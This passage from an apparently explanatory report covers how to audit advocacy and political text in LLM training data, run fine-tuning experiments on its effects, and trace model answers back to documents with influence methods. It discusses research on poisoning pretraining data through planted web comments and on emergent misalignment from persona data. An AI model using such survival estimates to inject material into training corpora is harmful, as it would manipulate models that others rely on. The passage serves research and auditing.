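| RefinedWeb | Pretraining | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile | Pretraining | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| Olmo 3 sample answers | Post-training | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.3 |
| Olmo 3 answer pairs | Post-training | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.5 |

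The post-training sets contained less than half as much political text as the pretraining sets, but what they had was more lopsided.

With samples this large, chance hardly matters. It puts the left-leaning share of Dolma 3 within about 0.06 percentage points of 3.84%. The classifier's mistakes matter much more. On news articles that people had already labelled, it found 75% of the right-leaning ones but only 59% of the left-leaning ones, and it called most of the others neutral. Ceron and colleagues therefore warn that they may have undercounted left-leaning text. A rough correction divides each share by the proportion that the classifier finds. For Dolma 3 this gives

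$$\frac{3.84/0.59}{2.17/0.75}\approx2.25$$

instead of 1.77. On a second test, which used documents from training data rather than news articles, the classifier found 81% of left-leaning documents and 89% of right-leaning ones. Those rates put the ratio at about 1.9.

False alarms are harder to correct. In the news test, the classifier assigned a political lean to 14% of the articles that people had called neutral. Its error rate must be much lower on ordinary web pages, since it assigned a lean to only 6% of Dolma 3. But because it labeled about 94% of Dolma 3 neutral, even a 1% error rate on neutral pages would mean that roughly a sixth of the documents it labeled political weren't. An auditor should measure errors on a test set with the same mix of text as the corpus, which usually means paying people to read many neutral pages.

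A classifier may also respond to names instead of arguments. Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2024), in *Bias in LLMs as Annotators*, found that telling language models which party had made a statement changed how they rated it. People in the original experiment showed this bias only with extreme parties, but the models showed it with moderate ones too. Those were early models, but an auditor can test a current one by swapping the names in a few hundred documents and checking whether the labels change.

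Ceron and colleagues checked their main result without a classifier by counting pages from 94 popular American news outlets. In Dolma 3, left-leaning outlets supplied 1.09% of documents and right-leaning outlets supplied 0.20%, so left-leaning outlets accounted for 84.6% of the pages from these sites. The classifier's result was in the same direction. However, 74 of the 94 outlets counted as left-leaning, so the left-leaning share would have been 79% even if every outlet had supplied the same number of pages.

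Counting political text doesn't measure motivated advocacy. The count would include a retired teacher's blog in favour of gun rights, even though the teacher may gain nothing if the law changes, while a software vendor's guide to secretly monitoring staff could easily pass as neutral and be missed. A lopsided count also doesn't prove that something is wrong with a corpus. Ceron and colleagues say explicitly that they aren't arguing for equal amounts of left-leaning and right-leaning text.

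### Comparing the data with the model's answers

The same team went on to compare the stances in the data with the stances of the models. A second classifier judged whether each political document supported or opposed eight broad policies, such as tighter limits on migration or more spending on welfare. For each policy they calculated

$$\text{stance}=\frac{S-O}{S+O},$$

where $S$ is the number of documents that support the policy and $O$ is the number that oppose it. The score runs from −1, when every document with a view is opposed, to 1, when every one is in favour. In RefinedWeb, 839 documents supported more environmental protection and 217 opposed it, which gives 0.59. For tougher policing and criminal justice, the counts were 705 and 919, which gives −0.13.

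The score leaves out neutral documents and the total amount of text. A corpus with ten documents on one side and two on the other gets the same score as one with 10,000 and 2,000, though the second would presumably affect a model far more. An audit should therefore publish the counts as well.

Measuring advocacy text also depends on judgements that people find difficult. Two annotators who labelled 200 documents by hand had an agreement score of 0.89 on environmental protection but only 0.48 on budget cuts, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. When human labels are that uncertain, nobody can say exactly how accurate a classifier is.

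Ceron and colleagues measured the models' stances using 239 policy statements from European voting-advice websites. They prompted the models with 72 versions of each statement, 30 times per version, and scored how consistently the models agreed or disagreed. They compared these scores with those of the training data across the eight policies. The average correlation was 0.88, where 1 would mean that the two sets of scores rise and fall together perfectly.

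The association is strong but rests on only eight points per model. For Falcon 2 and RefinedWeb, the correlation was also 0.88, with a plausible range of 0.46 to 0.98. For Pythia and the Pile, it was 0.66 and not statistically significant, which the team attributes to Pythia's many unusable answers.

A bigger problem with treating this correlation as evidence of where a model's views came from is that the four pretraining sets also correlate with one another, at 0.96 on average, so a model's answers would probably correlate well even with a corpus it had never trained on. Correlation also ignores strength, so a model with mild preferences could match a corpus full of strong ones perfectly if the pattern across the policies was the same. Ceron and colleagues acknowledge that their result doesn't show that changing the data would change the model. Establishing that would take a training experiment.

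### Estimating what survives curation

Both methods so far examine a finished corpus. A curator may also want to know how much of a particular kind of web text is likely to reach a corpus. Reader comments are a good example because people argue about norms in them, and because they share a page with the article, so a list of websites can't separate the two. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often comment text reaches a corpus. The paper is about deliberate manipulation, but its measurements are useful for ordinary comments too.

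They multiplied the chances of getting through each stage:

- Of 181,857 pages from a late-2025 Common Crawl scan, 3.4% had a comment system.
- On those pages, the comment text survived the extraction of plain text 71.9% of the time.
- Of the pages that remained, 5.5% passed the Dolma 3 filters.

Together these give

$$0.034\times0.719\times0.055\approx0.0013,$$

or about 0.13% of crawled pages.

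Each rate has to come from pages that passed the previous stage. Pages with comments may differ from other pages in length, language or quality, so an auditor can't assume that a filter's average survival rate for the whole web applies to them. The 5.5% rate comes from saved copies of pages in which the researchers had replaced the comments with test text. The filters passed 7.2% of pages with their original comments, which would raise the total to about 0.18% if text extraction treated both versions the same way.

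Graf and colleagues compare their 0.13% with Wikipedia, which supplies 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3. However, the first figure is a share of all crawled pages, while the second is a share of the finished corpus. If curation kept one crawled page in ten, including all the pages in the 0.13%, those pages would make up 1.3% of the corpus. Measured in words, the share would be far smaller, because a comment may be a few lines at the bottom of a long article.

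The estimate also covers every page that could carry a comment into a corpus, whatever the comment is about. Counting only advocacy would require a fourth factor, the share of those pages on which someone is campaigning. If that share were 2%, a figure invented for illustration, the result would be 27 crawled pages in a million.

Errors in the three rates multiply, so if each rate were one and a half times too high, the estimate would be more than three times too high. Graf and colleagues tested only one set of filters, and they warn that their first rate may overstate how many sites would accept a new comment. Their figure is best read as an order-of-magnitude estimate for one way of preparing data.

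The same approach gave a much clearer result for online advertisements. Graf and colleagues examined more than a million advertising slots on crawled pages and found no text advertisements in them, because adverts load only when a browser runs the page's code, which Common Crawl doesn't do. An interest group's banner adverts are therefore unlikely to reach a model through Common Crawl. The test didn't cover sponsored articles. Sites publish these as part of their own content, so they probably end up in the corpus much as other articles do.

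### Counting by motive

No audit seems to have counted the text from groups seeking to loosen a norm and sorted it by motive, though two projects come close.

Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safer Pretraining*, labelled three million pages from Common Crawl and two corpora derived from it, C4 and FineWeb. For each of five types of harm, they separated pages that discuss the harm from pages that promote it. The distinction is useful in any audit of advocacy because a medical article on anorexia and a forum that recommends it share much of their vocabulary. Pages that promote self-inflicted harm, a category that includes pro-anorexia communities, made up 0.9% of the Common Crawl sample, 0.4% of C4 and 1.6% of FineWeb.

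By those figures, such pages were more common after FineWeb's filtering than in the raw crawl. The evidence is weak, though, because the team's hand-labelled test set had only 12 pages that promoted self-inflicted harm, and 41% of the pages the classifier put in this category didn't belong there. For "ideological harm", which includes health disinformation and political radicalisation, 80% of the classifier's positive labels were right, but it found only 57% of the relevant pages. The labels also don't record who stands to gain, so pages by a sincere forum member and a paid writer would get the same label.

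In *propella-1*, Idahl, Droste and colleagues (2026) came closer to measuring motive. They trained small language models to label documents on 18 properties, and have published labels for more than three billion. One property, "commercial bias", is a five-step scale for how far commercial interests affect a text's objectivity. They found heavily commercial pages even in the top quality tier of Nemotron-CC, another large training corpus, so a high quality score doesn't rule out a sales pitch. The scale might miss advocacy by a government or campaigning charity with nothing to sell. The team checked its labels against another language model instead of people, and acknowledges that the two could share the same mistakes.

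Labelling takes little computation, since their most accurate model can process a million documents in about ten hours on a single graphics processor. But writers seldom state their motives, and text extraction may have removed the publisher's name. A person then has to look up the original page and find out who paid for it.

Rare subjects also need a different kind of sample. If one document in 100,000 defended the secret monitoring of employees, a random sample of 500,000 would contain about five, too few for a useful estimate, so auditors would have to search for the topic first. Ceron and colleagues describe two political audits that did this, one of documents about 32 US Supreme Court cases and one of C4 that used keywords for specific topics.

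A count by motive could combine such a search with checking by hand. Suppose the search finds 40,000 documents about secretly monitoring staff. Auditors pick 500 at random, look up the publishers, and find 35 in which a software vendor, or someone it pays, defends the practice. That is 7%, which suggests about 2,800 such documents in the whole set, with a range of roughly 1,900 to 3,700 after allowing for sampling error. The auditors would need to use the same method to count text from trade unions and others with a stake in keeping the norm against secret monitoring. Both totals would probably be too low, because search terms miss some documents and auditors would mistake some covertly sponsored text for independent work.

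## Running training experiments to see whether such text moves a model

To test whether advocacy text changes a model's answers, researchers train identical copies of one model on different sets of documents, then ask every copy the same questions. If the sets differ in only one respect, such as who wrote the documents, that difference is the likely cause of any consistent gap between the answers. Even a perfect count of advocacy text wouldn't show whether it has this effect.

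Most research teams cannot afford to repeat a whole pretraining run for every set of documents, so they usually fine-tune a finished open model, which means training it a little further. Many also save computation with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the model's original weights and trains a much smaller set of added ones.

### Why a before-and-after test isn't enough

Brach, Beltoft and colleagues (2026), in *The Moltbook Files*, fine-tuned a chatbot model on 232,000 posts from Moltbook, a forum where AI agents write the posts. The model's score on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, fell from 36.6% to 18.7% after the heaviest training. The score fell almost as far, to 21.4%, when the team trained another copy on a similar amount of text from Reddit, where people write most of the posts, so most of the drop may not be due to the Moltbook posts being machine-written.

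A little arithmetic separates the two causes. If $S$ is a model's score, then

$$S_{\text{test}}-S_{\text{untouched}}=(S_{\text{test}}-S_{\text{comparison}})+(S_{\text{comparison}}-S_{\text{untouched}}).$$

Training on Moltbook posts caused a total fall of 17.9 points, but training on Reddit posts caused a fall of 15.2, so only 2.7 points are specific to Moltbook. With the lightest training, Reddit posts caused a slightly larger fall than Moltbook posts. An experiment on advocacy therefore needs to compare the trained model with both an untouched model and a copy trained on similar text without the advocacy.

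### Scripted news from the Chinese state

Waight and colleagues used this design to test state media. They chose Llama 2 13B, an open model from Meta with 13 billion weights, partly because its pretraining had included very little Chinese. They trained three copies, each on a different kind of Chinese text:

- newspaper articles that the central government had scripted;
- other articles from state-controlled newspapers, which the team matched to the scripted ones by broad topic, year and length;
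- ordinary web pages from CulturaX of similar length, leaving out pages that shared much wording with state-coordinated text.

The team saved a version of each copy after every 6,400 training examples, up to 64,000. They then gave every saved version, and the original model, the same short training in following instructions, mostly in English, so that they could answer questions. The team asked them 144 questions in Chinese about China's leaders, institutions and political system. For each question, GPT-4o judged whether the further-trained model or the original gave the answer more favourable to China. If the extra training had made no difference, GPT-4o would have picked the further-trained model about half the time.

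After 6,400 examples of scripted news, it won almost 80% of the time. The other two kinds of text also made the answers more favourable, but less so.

The comparison with ordinary Chinese web pages shows that not just any Chinese text would have had the same effect. But those pages account for part of the shift, so the 80% figure overstates the influence of scripted news. The comparison with unscripted articles rules out a general effect of training on newspaper articles about similar subjects from the same years.

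However, the articles were matched only by broad categories such as "business and finance" and "local politics", so the scripted articles may have covered different events from the unscripted ones. Both newspaper sets also came from state-controlled papers, so the gap between them measures the effect of scripting, not of state control as a whole. A fourth set, of independent Chinese journalism, would have been useful, and the gap between it and the scripted news might well have been larger.

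A win rate measures how often answers became more favourable, not by how much, and some of the changes were large. Asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model and the copy trained on web pages both said yes. The copy trained on unscripted news said no and described the system as a hybrid, while the copy trained on scripted news called China a democracy. But when asked whether local elections are fair, the copy trained on web pages said yes and wrongly added that China has a multi-party system. A single striking answer is therefore weak evidence of how a set of documents affects a model. Scripted news still had the largest effect when GPT-4o rated each answer separately instead of comparing it with the original model's.

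With 144 questions, a win rate of 80% has a margin of error of about 6.5 percentage points. This accounts for chance variation in which questions the team asked, but not for chance variation between training runs. The main findings did hold, however, when the team trained fewer added weights and when they repeated the experiment on a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B.

The effect was strongest in Chinese. It spread most to Japanese and, to a lesser extent, Korean, which share some tokens with Chinese, and less to English. Answers about other countries changed much less than answers about China, so the training hadn't simply made the model more positive about every government. Translating the instruction examples used in later training into Chinese weakened the effect, which suggests that this later training matters too.

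Waight and colleagues think their argument extends to companies, interest groups and religious denominations. They expect an institution to have the most influence when it produces a lot of text, phrases its main ideas consistently, and writes in a language that is scarce in the training data and mostly confined to one country. An English-language trade association might meet the first two conditions, but its text would compete with far more text from other people.

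### Two encyclopaedias

Training texts can be matched more closely when two sources cover the same subjects. In *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates*, Elbouanani, Taleb and colleagues (2026) used 52,304 articles that appear in both Wikipedia and Grokipedia, an encyclopaedia written by xAI's Grok model. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on the Wikipedia versions and another on the Grokipedia versions.

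The team had the models debate simulated users with different political leanings, rather than asking for the models' opinions. Other language models judged whether each reply accepted the user's argument. After training on Wikipedia, the smaller of two models, Qwen3-8B, was 13.1 percentage points more likely to accept arguments from left-wing users than from right-wing ones. After training on Grokipedia, it was 1.2 points less likely to do so. For the larger Qwen3-32B, the gap was 8.6 points with Wikipedia and 0.1 with Grokipedia.

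This comes closer than a survey to measuring a disposition, because it concerns how a model treats people who argue with it. It also shows that training text can affect behaviour it never demonstrates, since encyclopaedia articles don't contain debates with users. But besides their politics, the two encyclopaedias cite different sources, and volunteers write one while a language model writes the other. The experiment doesn't show which difference mattered most.

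### Wording

In *Assert, don't describe*, Brazilek and Dunn (2026) tested ten features of writing about animal welfare to see which ones influence models. Brazilek works at Compassion Aligned Machine Learning, and the paper gives advice to people who write about animal welfare, so its authors have a stake in the subject. They published their data and code.

For each feature, they wrote 100 pairs of passages, each about 140 characters long. Both passages in a pair described the same situation, but only one had the feature. In a pair about an animal trapped in a ventilation shaft, one passage called rescue a "moral duty" and neglect a form of "cruelty". The other mentioned a "protocol" for removing animals and the risk of obstruction and contamination.

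For each feature, they trained one copy of a model on the 100 passages with it and another on the 100 without it. They did this five times, each time with a different random seed, which controls the chance elements of training. They used two base models, Llama 3.2 1B and the roughly seven times larger Mistral 7B, for a total of 200 training runs.

The test had 50 questions, each with two ready-made answers. One answer took the animals' side, while the other acknowledged the concern but reached a different conclusion. The two answers shared nearly all their vocabulary about animal welfare, so a model couldn't favour one merely because words such as "suffering" had become more familiar. For each question, the researchers calculated

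$$\text{preference}=\frac{\log P(\text{pro-welfare answer})}{\text{its length in tokens}}-\frac{\log P(\text{other answer})}{\text{its length in tokens}}$$

and averaged the results. A positive score means that the model gives the pro-welfare answers a higher probability per token.

The researchers matched the vocabulary because of a mistake in a previous version, where they measured how well the trained models predicted text about animal welfare. Moral vocabulary and hedging seemed to have strong effects, but these nearly disappeared once both passages in a pair used the same welfare words. The models had learned which words were likely, and the researchers had mistaken this for a change of stance.

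The table gives the average score after training on passages with each feature, minus the score after training on passages without it. An asterisk marks results that weren't statistically significant.

| Feature of the passages | Llama 3.2 1B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Confident claims | +0.192 | +0.013* |
| Moral vocabulary | +0.174 | +0.073 |
| Emotion words | +0.171 | +0.043* |
| Evaluative claims | +0.164 | +0.039* |
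| Storytelling | +0.162 | +0.029 |
| Severe harm | +0.103 | +0.110 |
| Events happening now | +0.069 | +0.069 |
| First person | +0.003* | no clear effect |
| Concrete sensory detail | −0.064 | −0.072 |
| Hedging | −0.142 | −0.095 |

The five largest effects on Llama were much smaller on Mistral, while the effects of severe harm, present events and concrete detail were about the same on both. Brazilek and Dunn suggest that 100 short passages are barely enough to shift a model of Mistral's size.

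Before any of this training, both models gave the pro-welfare answer the higher probability on 48 of the 50 questions, or 96%. The number of pro-welfare choices could rise by only two, so the researchers relied on the preference score, which has no such ceiling. Because both models already leaned towards the advocates' side, the results don't show whether the same writing could change a model that leaned the other way, which is often the starting point when people want to loosen a norm.

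Many of the Llama models also ended up less favourable to animals than the untouched one, which scored +0.774. After training on confident passages, Llama scored +0.688, and after training on tentative ones, +0.496. The earlier equation gives

$$-0.086=(+0.192)+(-0.278).$$

Training on tentative passages lowered the score by 0.278, and confident wording reduced that drop by 0.192. The original model favoured the pro-welfare answers by a factor of about 2.2 per token. The factor fell to 2.0 after training on the confident passages and 1.6 after the tentative ones. Confident wording therefore preserved more of the existing stance but didn't strengthen it.

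Brazilek and Dunn attribute the general fall to the narrow training text. A small model trained only on 100 short, similar passages loses some of the broader tendencies it had already learned. Among the passages with a given feature, only those with moral vocabulary, evaluative claims or severe harm raised Llama above its starting point. Mistral mostly stayed at or slightly above its starting point.

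They explain the pattern by proposing that a model learns a position from text that asserts one, but learns only the scene from text that describes a scene. This fits the moral vocabulary passages well but the confident passages less well, because their example of confidence is a statement that sensors have "conclusively confirmed" the presence of a trapped animal, which takes no position on how anyone should treat the animal.

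The style of the test answers could explain some of the results. Brazilek and Dunn acknowledge that the pro-welfare answers tend to be more declarative, while the others make more concessions. Training on confident sentences might raise the probability of other confident sentences, whatever they are about. Researchers could check this by writing hedged pro-welfare answers and blunt answers on the other side. The Mistral results are another reason for caution, because hedging had a clear effect and confidence had almost none, even though removing hedges and adding confidence are nearly the same edit.

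The results repeated across the five seeds, but every run used the same passages and questions, so the results might differ with another set of 100 passages. The researchers also tested ten features on each model, which makes a chance finding more likely. A common correction for ten tests lowers the significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.005. All nine significant Llama results meet it, but on Mistral only severe harm and concrete detail clearly do, and moral vocabulary (p = 0.049) doesn't.

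If the hedging result holds up elsewhere, legitimate dissenters who qualify their claims carefully would have less influence on a model than campaigners who don't, even if both groups produced the same amount of text.

### Communities that relax a norm

The closest published work on groups that loosen norms is about diet and eating disorders. Chu, He and colleagues (2024), in *Improving and Assessing the Fidelity of Large Language Models Alignment*, collected 2.6 million tweets about dieting, weight loss and body image. They grouped users by who retweeted whom and identified six communities, including one that promotes eating disorders and one that opposes them. They fine-tuned a copy of Llama 3 on up to 10,000 tweets from each community, together with 52,000 general instruction-and-answer examples.

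Each copy answered a questionnaire that clinicians use to screen people for eating disorders. The copy trained on text from the pro-eating-disorder community scored 45.0 for concern about body image, where a higher score means a greater risk. The keto and diet copy scored 33.3, the weight-loss drugs copy 16.7 and the body image copy 15.0. The copies trained on healthy-lifestyle tweets and on tweets against eating disorders both scored 13.3.

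Because all six copies began as the same model and received the same general examples, the tweets probably explain most of the differences. So about 10,000 short posts can make a model express attitudes that most people consider harmful. But Chu and colleagues wanted to imitate each community in order to study it, not to test how its posts affect an ordinary chatbot. They presented each tweet as the answer to an instruction such as "What would you tweet?", which trains a model to write as a member of the community. The questionnaire was about the speaker's own body and eating. A model could answer it as a member would and still give sensible advice to someone who asks for lunch ideas.

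The models also imitated some communities better than others. By one measure of similarity, the tweets from the model trained on the weight-loss drugs community were less like the real ones than those from a model that had only been shown 250 samples. The weight-loss model's low risk score may therefore mean only that the training failed to capture that community. This is unfortunate because drugs are the subject where a commercial interest is easiest to imagine.

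The more recent *Food Noise & False Safety* (2026) warns that models may present disordered eating habits from online communities as ordinary nutritional advice, but it does not test this through training. Instead, it varies the wording of users' requests.

Members of pro-eating-disorder communities gain little from their posts, so even these results concern a different kind of group from a company or trade association. A direct test could use the earlier example of secretly recording employees' screens. Researchers would train one copy of a model on vendors' articles defending the practice, another on trade union articles opposing it, and a third on neutral articles about the same software. They would then ask each copy for its opinion of the practice and for help with a remote team that keeps missing deadlines. Nobody seems to have published such an experiment.

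### From fine-tuning to pretraining

All these experiments use far less text than pretraining does, but in a far more concentrated form. The state media experiment used 6,400 examples of at most 512 tokens each, or at most 3.3 million tokens in total. That would be about one token in 1.8 million in a corpus the size of Olmo 3's, but it was the only text the model was learning from during the experiment.

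A real corpus can also contain much more advocacy than an experiment does. CulturaX contains hundreds of documents that match state-coordinated text for each of the 6,400 examples that shifted Llama 2. So fine-tuning exaggerates how concentrated the text is but may understate how much of it there is, and it's hard to know the net effect of those errors.

The amount of competing text makes a large difference. Suppose 30% of the documents on some question favour one side, and that side adds 6,400 more. If the corpus already had a million documents on the question, the favourable share rises to 30.4%. If it had only 5,000, the share rises to 69%. This calculation simplifies by counting every document equally, but it helps explain why a model with little Chinese training shifted so easily. It also suggests that advocacy could have the most effect on practices that few other people write about.

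The order of training also matters. A model tends to lose some of what it learned earlier as it trains on new text, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. In fine-tuning, the advocacy comes near the end, whereas pretraining usually scatters it among other text. Waight and colleagues point this out, and describe their experiment as showing a plausible mechanism rather than replicating how companies train models.

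The format of the text can change the result too. An example comes from research on emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly on unrelated subjects. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, searched a million web documents for those most closely linked to harmful personas in a model, and found many stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on the documents themselves didn't reliably cause broad misalignment, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that a language model had written from the same material did.

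*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) similarly found that natural human-written data caused broad misalignment only in models that were already slightly misaligned or that became slightly incoherent. Broad misalignment is more extreme than a shift in stance, and Vetter and colleagues can't say whether the question-and-answer layout or the machine-written phrasing mattered more. Still, their result is a reason to expect tweets scattered through a pretraining corpus to have less effect than the same tweets presented as model answers. The state media and animal-welfare experiments trained models on plain passages, which is closer to pretraining.

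Fine-tuning is therefore better at showing the direction of an effect than its size. It can show that a model is able to pick up a stance from a certain kind of text, and that one kind of text moves it more than another. A figure such as 80% doesn't predict how much the same articles would affect a commercial model.

Researchers could narrow the gap by mixing advocacy into ordinary text at several concentrations, such as 10%, 1% and 0.1%, and measuring how quickly the effect shrinks. They can also pretrain small models from scratch on altered corpora, as some teams have done with text about AI and with posts from the forum 4chan. Pretraining from scratch solves the problems of order and format, but small models may be easier to move than large ones, as Llama was in the wording experiment.

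## Tracing a model's answers back to the documents behind them

When a finished model gives a worrying answer, a curator often has to find the documents that taught it to do so among billions of others. Data attribution methods estimate how much each training document contributed to a given output. Training experiments work in the opposite direction, with researchers choosing the documents first and then seeing what the model does.

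### What removing a document would change

These methods try to determine how a model's answer would differ if the developer had left a particular document out of the training data. The direct way is to train the model again without that document. For the largest Olmo 3 model, this would take about 47 days of pretraining for every document tested.

Influence functions, which come from statistics, estimate the result without retraining. For a training document $z$ and a query $q$, meaning a question together with one particular answer, the score is

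$$\text{influence}(z,q)=\nabla L(q)^{\top}\,H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z).$$

$L$ is the penalty that training is designed to reduce. The query's gradient, $\nabla L(q)$, lists how fast the penalty on the answer would rise if each of the model's weights increased slightly. The document's gradient, $\nabla L(z)$, is the same kind of list for the document. If the two gradients point in the same direction, learning from the document also made the answer more likely.

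$H$ is the Hessian, which measures curvature, or how tightly the training data as a whole constrain the weights. Multiplying by its inverse, $H^{-1}$, shrinks a document's effect on tightly constrained weights and enlarges it on loosely constrained ones.

An invented model with only two weights shows how the parts fit together. One weight affects how the model writes about offices in general, and the other affects how it writes about secret monitoring. Real weights rarely have such neat roles. The query is the answer "Yes, an employer may record staff in secret." The 100 training documents include a guide to office rotas and a vendor's article in favour of secret recording.

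| | Office weight | Monitoring weight |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient of the query | 1 | 1 |
| Gradient of the rota guide | 3 | 0 |
| Gradient of the vendor's article | 0 | 2 |
| Curvature | 6 | 1 |

To score a document, multiply its gradient by the query's, weight by weight, divide each product by the curvature, and add the results:

$$\text{guide}=\frac{1\times3}{6}+\frac{1\times0}{1}=0.5,\qquad \text{article}=\frac{1\times0}{6}+\frac{1\times2}{1}=2.$$

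A positive score means that removing the document would raise the penalty on the answer, making the answer less likely. Dividing the score by the number of documents gives the size of the rise, about 0.02 for the article and 0.005 for the guide. Without the curvature, the guide would have scored higher than the article, 3 to 2. The guide pushes hard on the office weight, but so do many other documents, and they would keep that weight almost unchanged if the guide were removed.

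The formula's assumptions usually don't hold for language models. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) explains that the formula assumes training has reached a point where no small change to the weights would reduce the penalty, but developers normally stop earlier. Retraining is also partly random, so two runs on identical data produce somewhat different models, and that variation can obscure the effect of one document.

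Removing documents one at a time can miss the effect of a group, which is a serious weakness for studying campaigns. When 500 supporters make the same point in their own words, removing one page changes almost nothing because the other 499 remain. Adding up those 500 tiny effects could badly underestimate the effect of removing all the pages.

### TrackStar and MAGIC

The Hessian of a model with 8 billion weights has 64 billion billion entries, so it is far too large to store, let alone invert. Practical methods therefore approximate the formula or avoid it.

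TrackStar, which Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, developed at Google, approximates it in four steps:

1. Calculate each passage's gradient, and divide every entry by its typical size so that a few erratic weights don't dominate.
2. Compress the gradient from billions of numbers to 65,536 with a random projection, which roughly preserves how similar any two gradients are.
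3. Correct for curvature, using a much smaller matrix estimated from how the compressed gradients vary together. Mixing in gradients from the queries plays down anything the queries all share, such as a standard opening.
4. Scale every list to the same length, so that long passages don't win merely by having large gradients, and multiply the query's list by each passage's.

The single pass over the corpus takes the most computation. The compressed gradients for 365 million passages and an 8-billion-weight model filled 87 terabytes. Once they are on disk, a curator can test new questions against them without repeating that pass.

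Chang and colleagues compared TrackStar with BM25, a keyword search, on several thousand factual questions. BM25 put a passage stating the fact among its top ten 84.5% of the time, and TrackStar only 51.5%. But when they trained the model for one more step on a retrieved passage, TrackStar's passages raised the probability of the answer more than two and a half times as much as BM25's did. So the documents that most affect an answer often don't state it. Some of TrackStar's choices were noise, and others reinforced a general association. For example, for a question about which country the Munich Symphony Orchestra came from, its top passage was a recording credit for an orchestra in Amsterdam.

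MAGIC avoids the Hessian altogether. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, give every training document an importance $w_i$, which is normally 1 and would be 0 if the document were missing. The software records the training run, then works backwards through every step to calculate how the penalty on the query, $f$, would respond to a tiny change in each document's importance. The predicted effect of removing document $i$ is

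$$\Delta f\approx-\frac{\partial f}{\partial w_i}.$$

Researchers tested MAGIC on Google's Gemma 2B by removing random 1% portions of the fine-tuning data and retraining the model. MAGIC's predictions had a correlation of 0.97 with the actual changes. Its accuracy falls as a larger share of the data is removed, because it extrapolates in a straight line from the full dataset, while the true response curves. It is therefore less reliable for predicting what happens when a curator removes everything one side wrote.

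Each query takes three to five times as much compute as the training run, so 80 separate questions would take 80 times that. Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, point out that one backward pass can also measure a weighted combination of queries, so a curator who needs only the average over 80 questions can get it in one pass. They also developed two ways to estimate the separate results from a limited number of passes, though they tested these on small models, the larger with 92 million weights.

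Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) compared the accuracy of the two methods in *Bergson*, a free software library that includes both. They fine-tuned the small model GPT-2 on Wikipedia text, retrained it 400 times with random parts of the data missing, and checked how well each method had predicted the order of the results. MAGIC scored 0.98, where 1 is a perfect match, and TrackStar scored 0.18. Two methods that require an intermediate amount of computation scored 0.39 and 0.26. TrackStar gives up accuracy to handle a whole corpus, so its rankings are better treated as leads to check than as measurements.

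MAGIC, by contrast, needs a record of the training run. When a developer publishes only the finished weights, outsiders can apply it only to further training they do themselves. Wührl, Ruckdeschel and colleagues (2026) note in *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models* that outsiders usually lack even the training documents for commercial chatbots.

### Tracing the Wikipedia edits

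*Small edits, large models*, by Jasmine Brazilek, Maria Navas and Alexa Gnauck, applies both methods to real advocacy. The Pro-Animal Wikipedians, a loose coalition of volunteers, had made 125 tracked edits to 115 Wikipedia pages. They added sourced material about animal welfare to articles on subjects such as restaurant chains, supermarkets and politicians.

For the TrackStar test, the researchers took 36 of the volunteers' welfare sections and paired each with a section on another subject from the same article, such as the company's history. They wrote 80 questions about animal welfare ("What is Supermarket D's animal welfare policy?") and 90 about other matters ("How many stores does Supermarket D have?"). For each question, TrackStar ranked the 72 sections by comparing gradients in Llama 3.1 8B.

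For the MAGIC test, they fine-tuned the smaller Llama 3.2 1B on 118 of the volunteers' sections and 118 random passages from other Wikipedia articles. They repeated this with five random seeds, which changed the order of the documents. In both tests half the candidates came from the volunteers, so if the ranking were unrelated to the edits, about 50% of the top-ranked candidates would be theirs.

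| Share of top-ranked documents that were the volunteers' | Welfare questions | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| TrackStar, top five | 68.0% | 51.7% |
| TrackStar, top ten | 66.6% | 49.4% |
| MAGIC, top ten | 100% with every seed | 40–60% |

With TrackStar, an average of 3.4 of the top five sections were the volunteers', compared with 2.5 expected by chance. If the volunteers' sections had ranked highly just because they were longer or better written, they should also have ranked highly for questions about store numbers.

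The researchers also checked MAGIC's predictions by leaving out five subsets of the documents in each run, and the predicted order of the results matched the actual order in all ten runs. The paper puts the probability of such a match by chance at less than one in 10<sup>23</sup> per run, but the correct figure is about one in 120, because five results can be ordered in only 120 ways. Ten matches are still convincing evidence that the method worked on this small dataset.

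Sections with specific, dated commitments tended to be the most influential. One that reached the top ten with four of the five seeds described a restaurant group's pledge to phase out eggs from caged hens and a campaign group's complaint about slow progress. Scorecard ratings and politicians' brief statements of position did not consistently rank near the top.

Finally, the team fine-tuned one copy of Llama 3.2 1B on only the volunteers' sections and another on only the random passages. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options a model has for the next token, so lower perplexity means better prediction.

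| Model | Perplexity on the volunteers' text | Perplexity on the random passages |
|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 11.9 | 15.5 |
| Trained on the volunteers' text | 8.4 | 16.1 |
| Trained on the random passages | 12.4 | 11.4 |

The researchers emphasise the gap between 8.4 and 12.4, a 32% reduction. Compared with the untouched model, the reduction is 29%. The abstract describes the welfare text as "held-out", meaning that the model had not trained on it, but the methods section describes no such split. The researchers seem to have tested each model on the passages it had just trained on, and training on almost any text makes that text easier to predict.

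### Did the edits change the model's values?

The paper's experiments support the claim that text about animal welfare helps a model predict text about animal welfare. The title makes a broader claim, that Wikipedia advocacy "shapes LLM values".

The MAGIC test compared the volunteers' sections with random Wikipedia passages. On a question about a supermarket's eggs, a section about that supermarket's eggs should rank above a passage on an unrelated subject, regardless of who wrote it or why. The TrackStar comparison is better because both sections come from the same article, but only one of them is about welfare. Neither test included welfare text by people outside the campaign, such as a supermarket's press release about cage-free eggs, which might have ranked just as highly. The researchers acknowledge this gap and suggest testing such text in future work.

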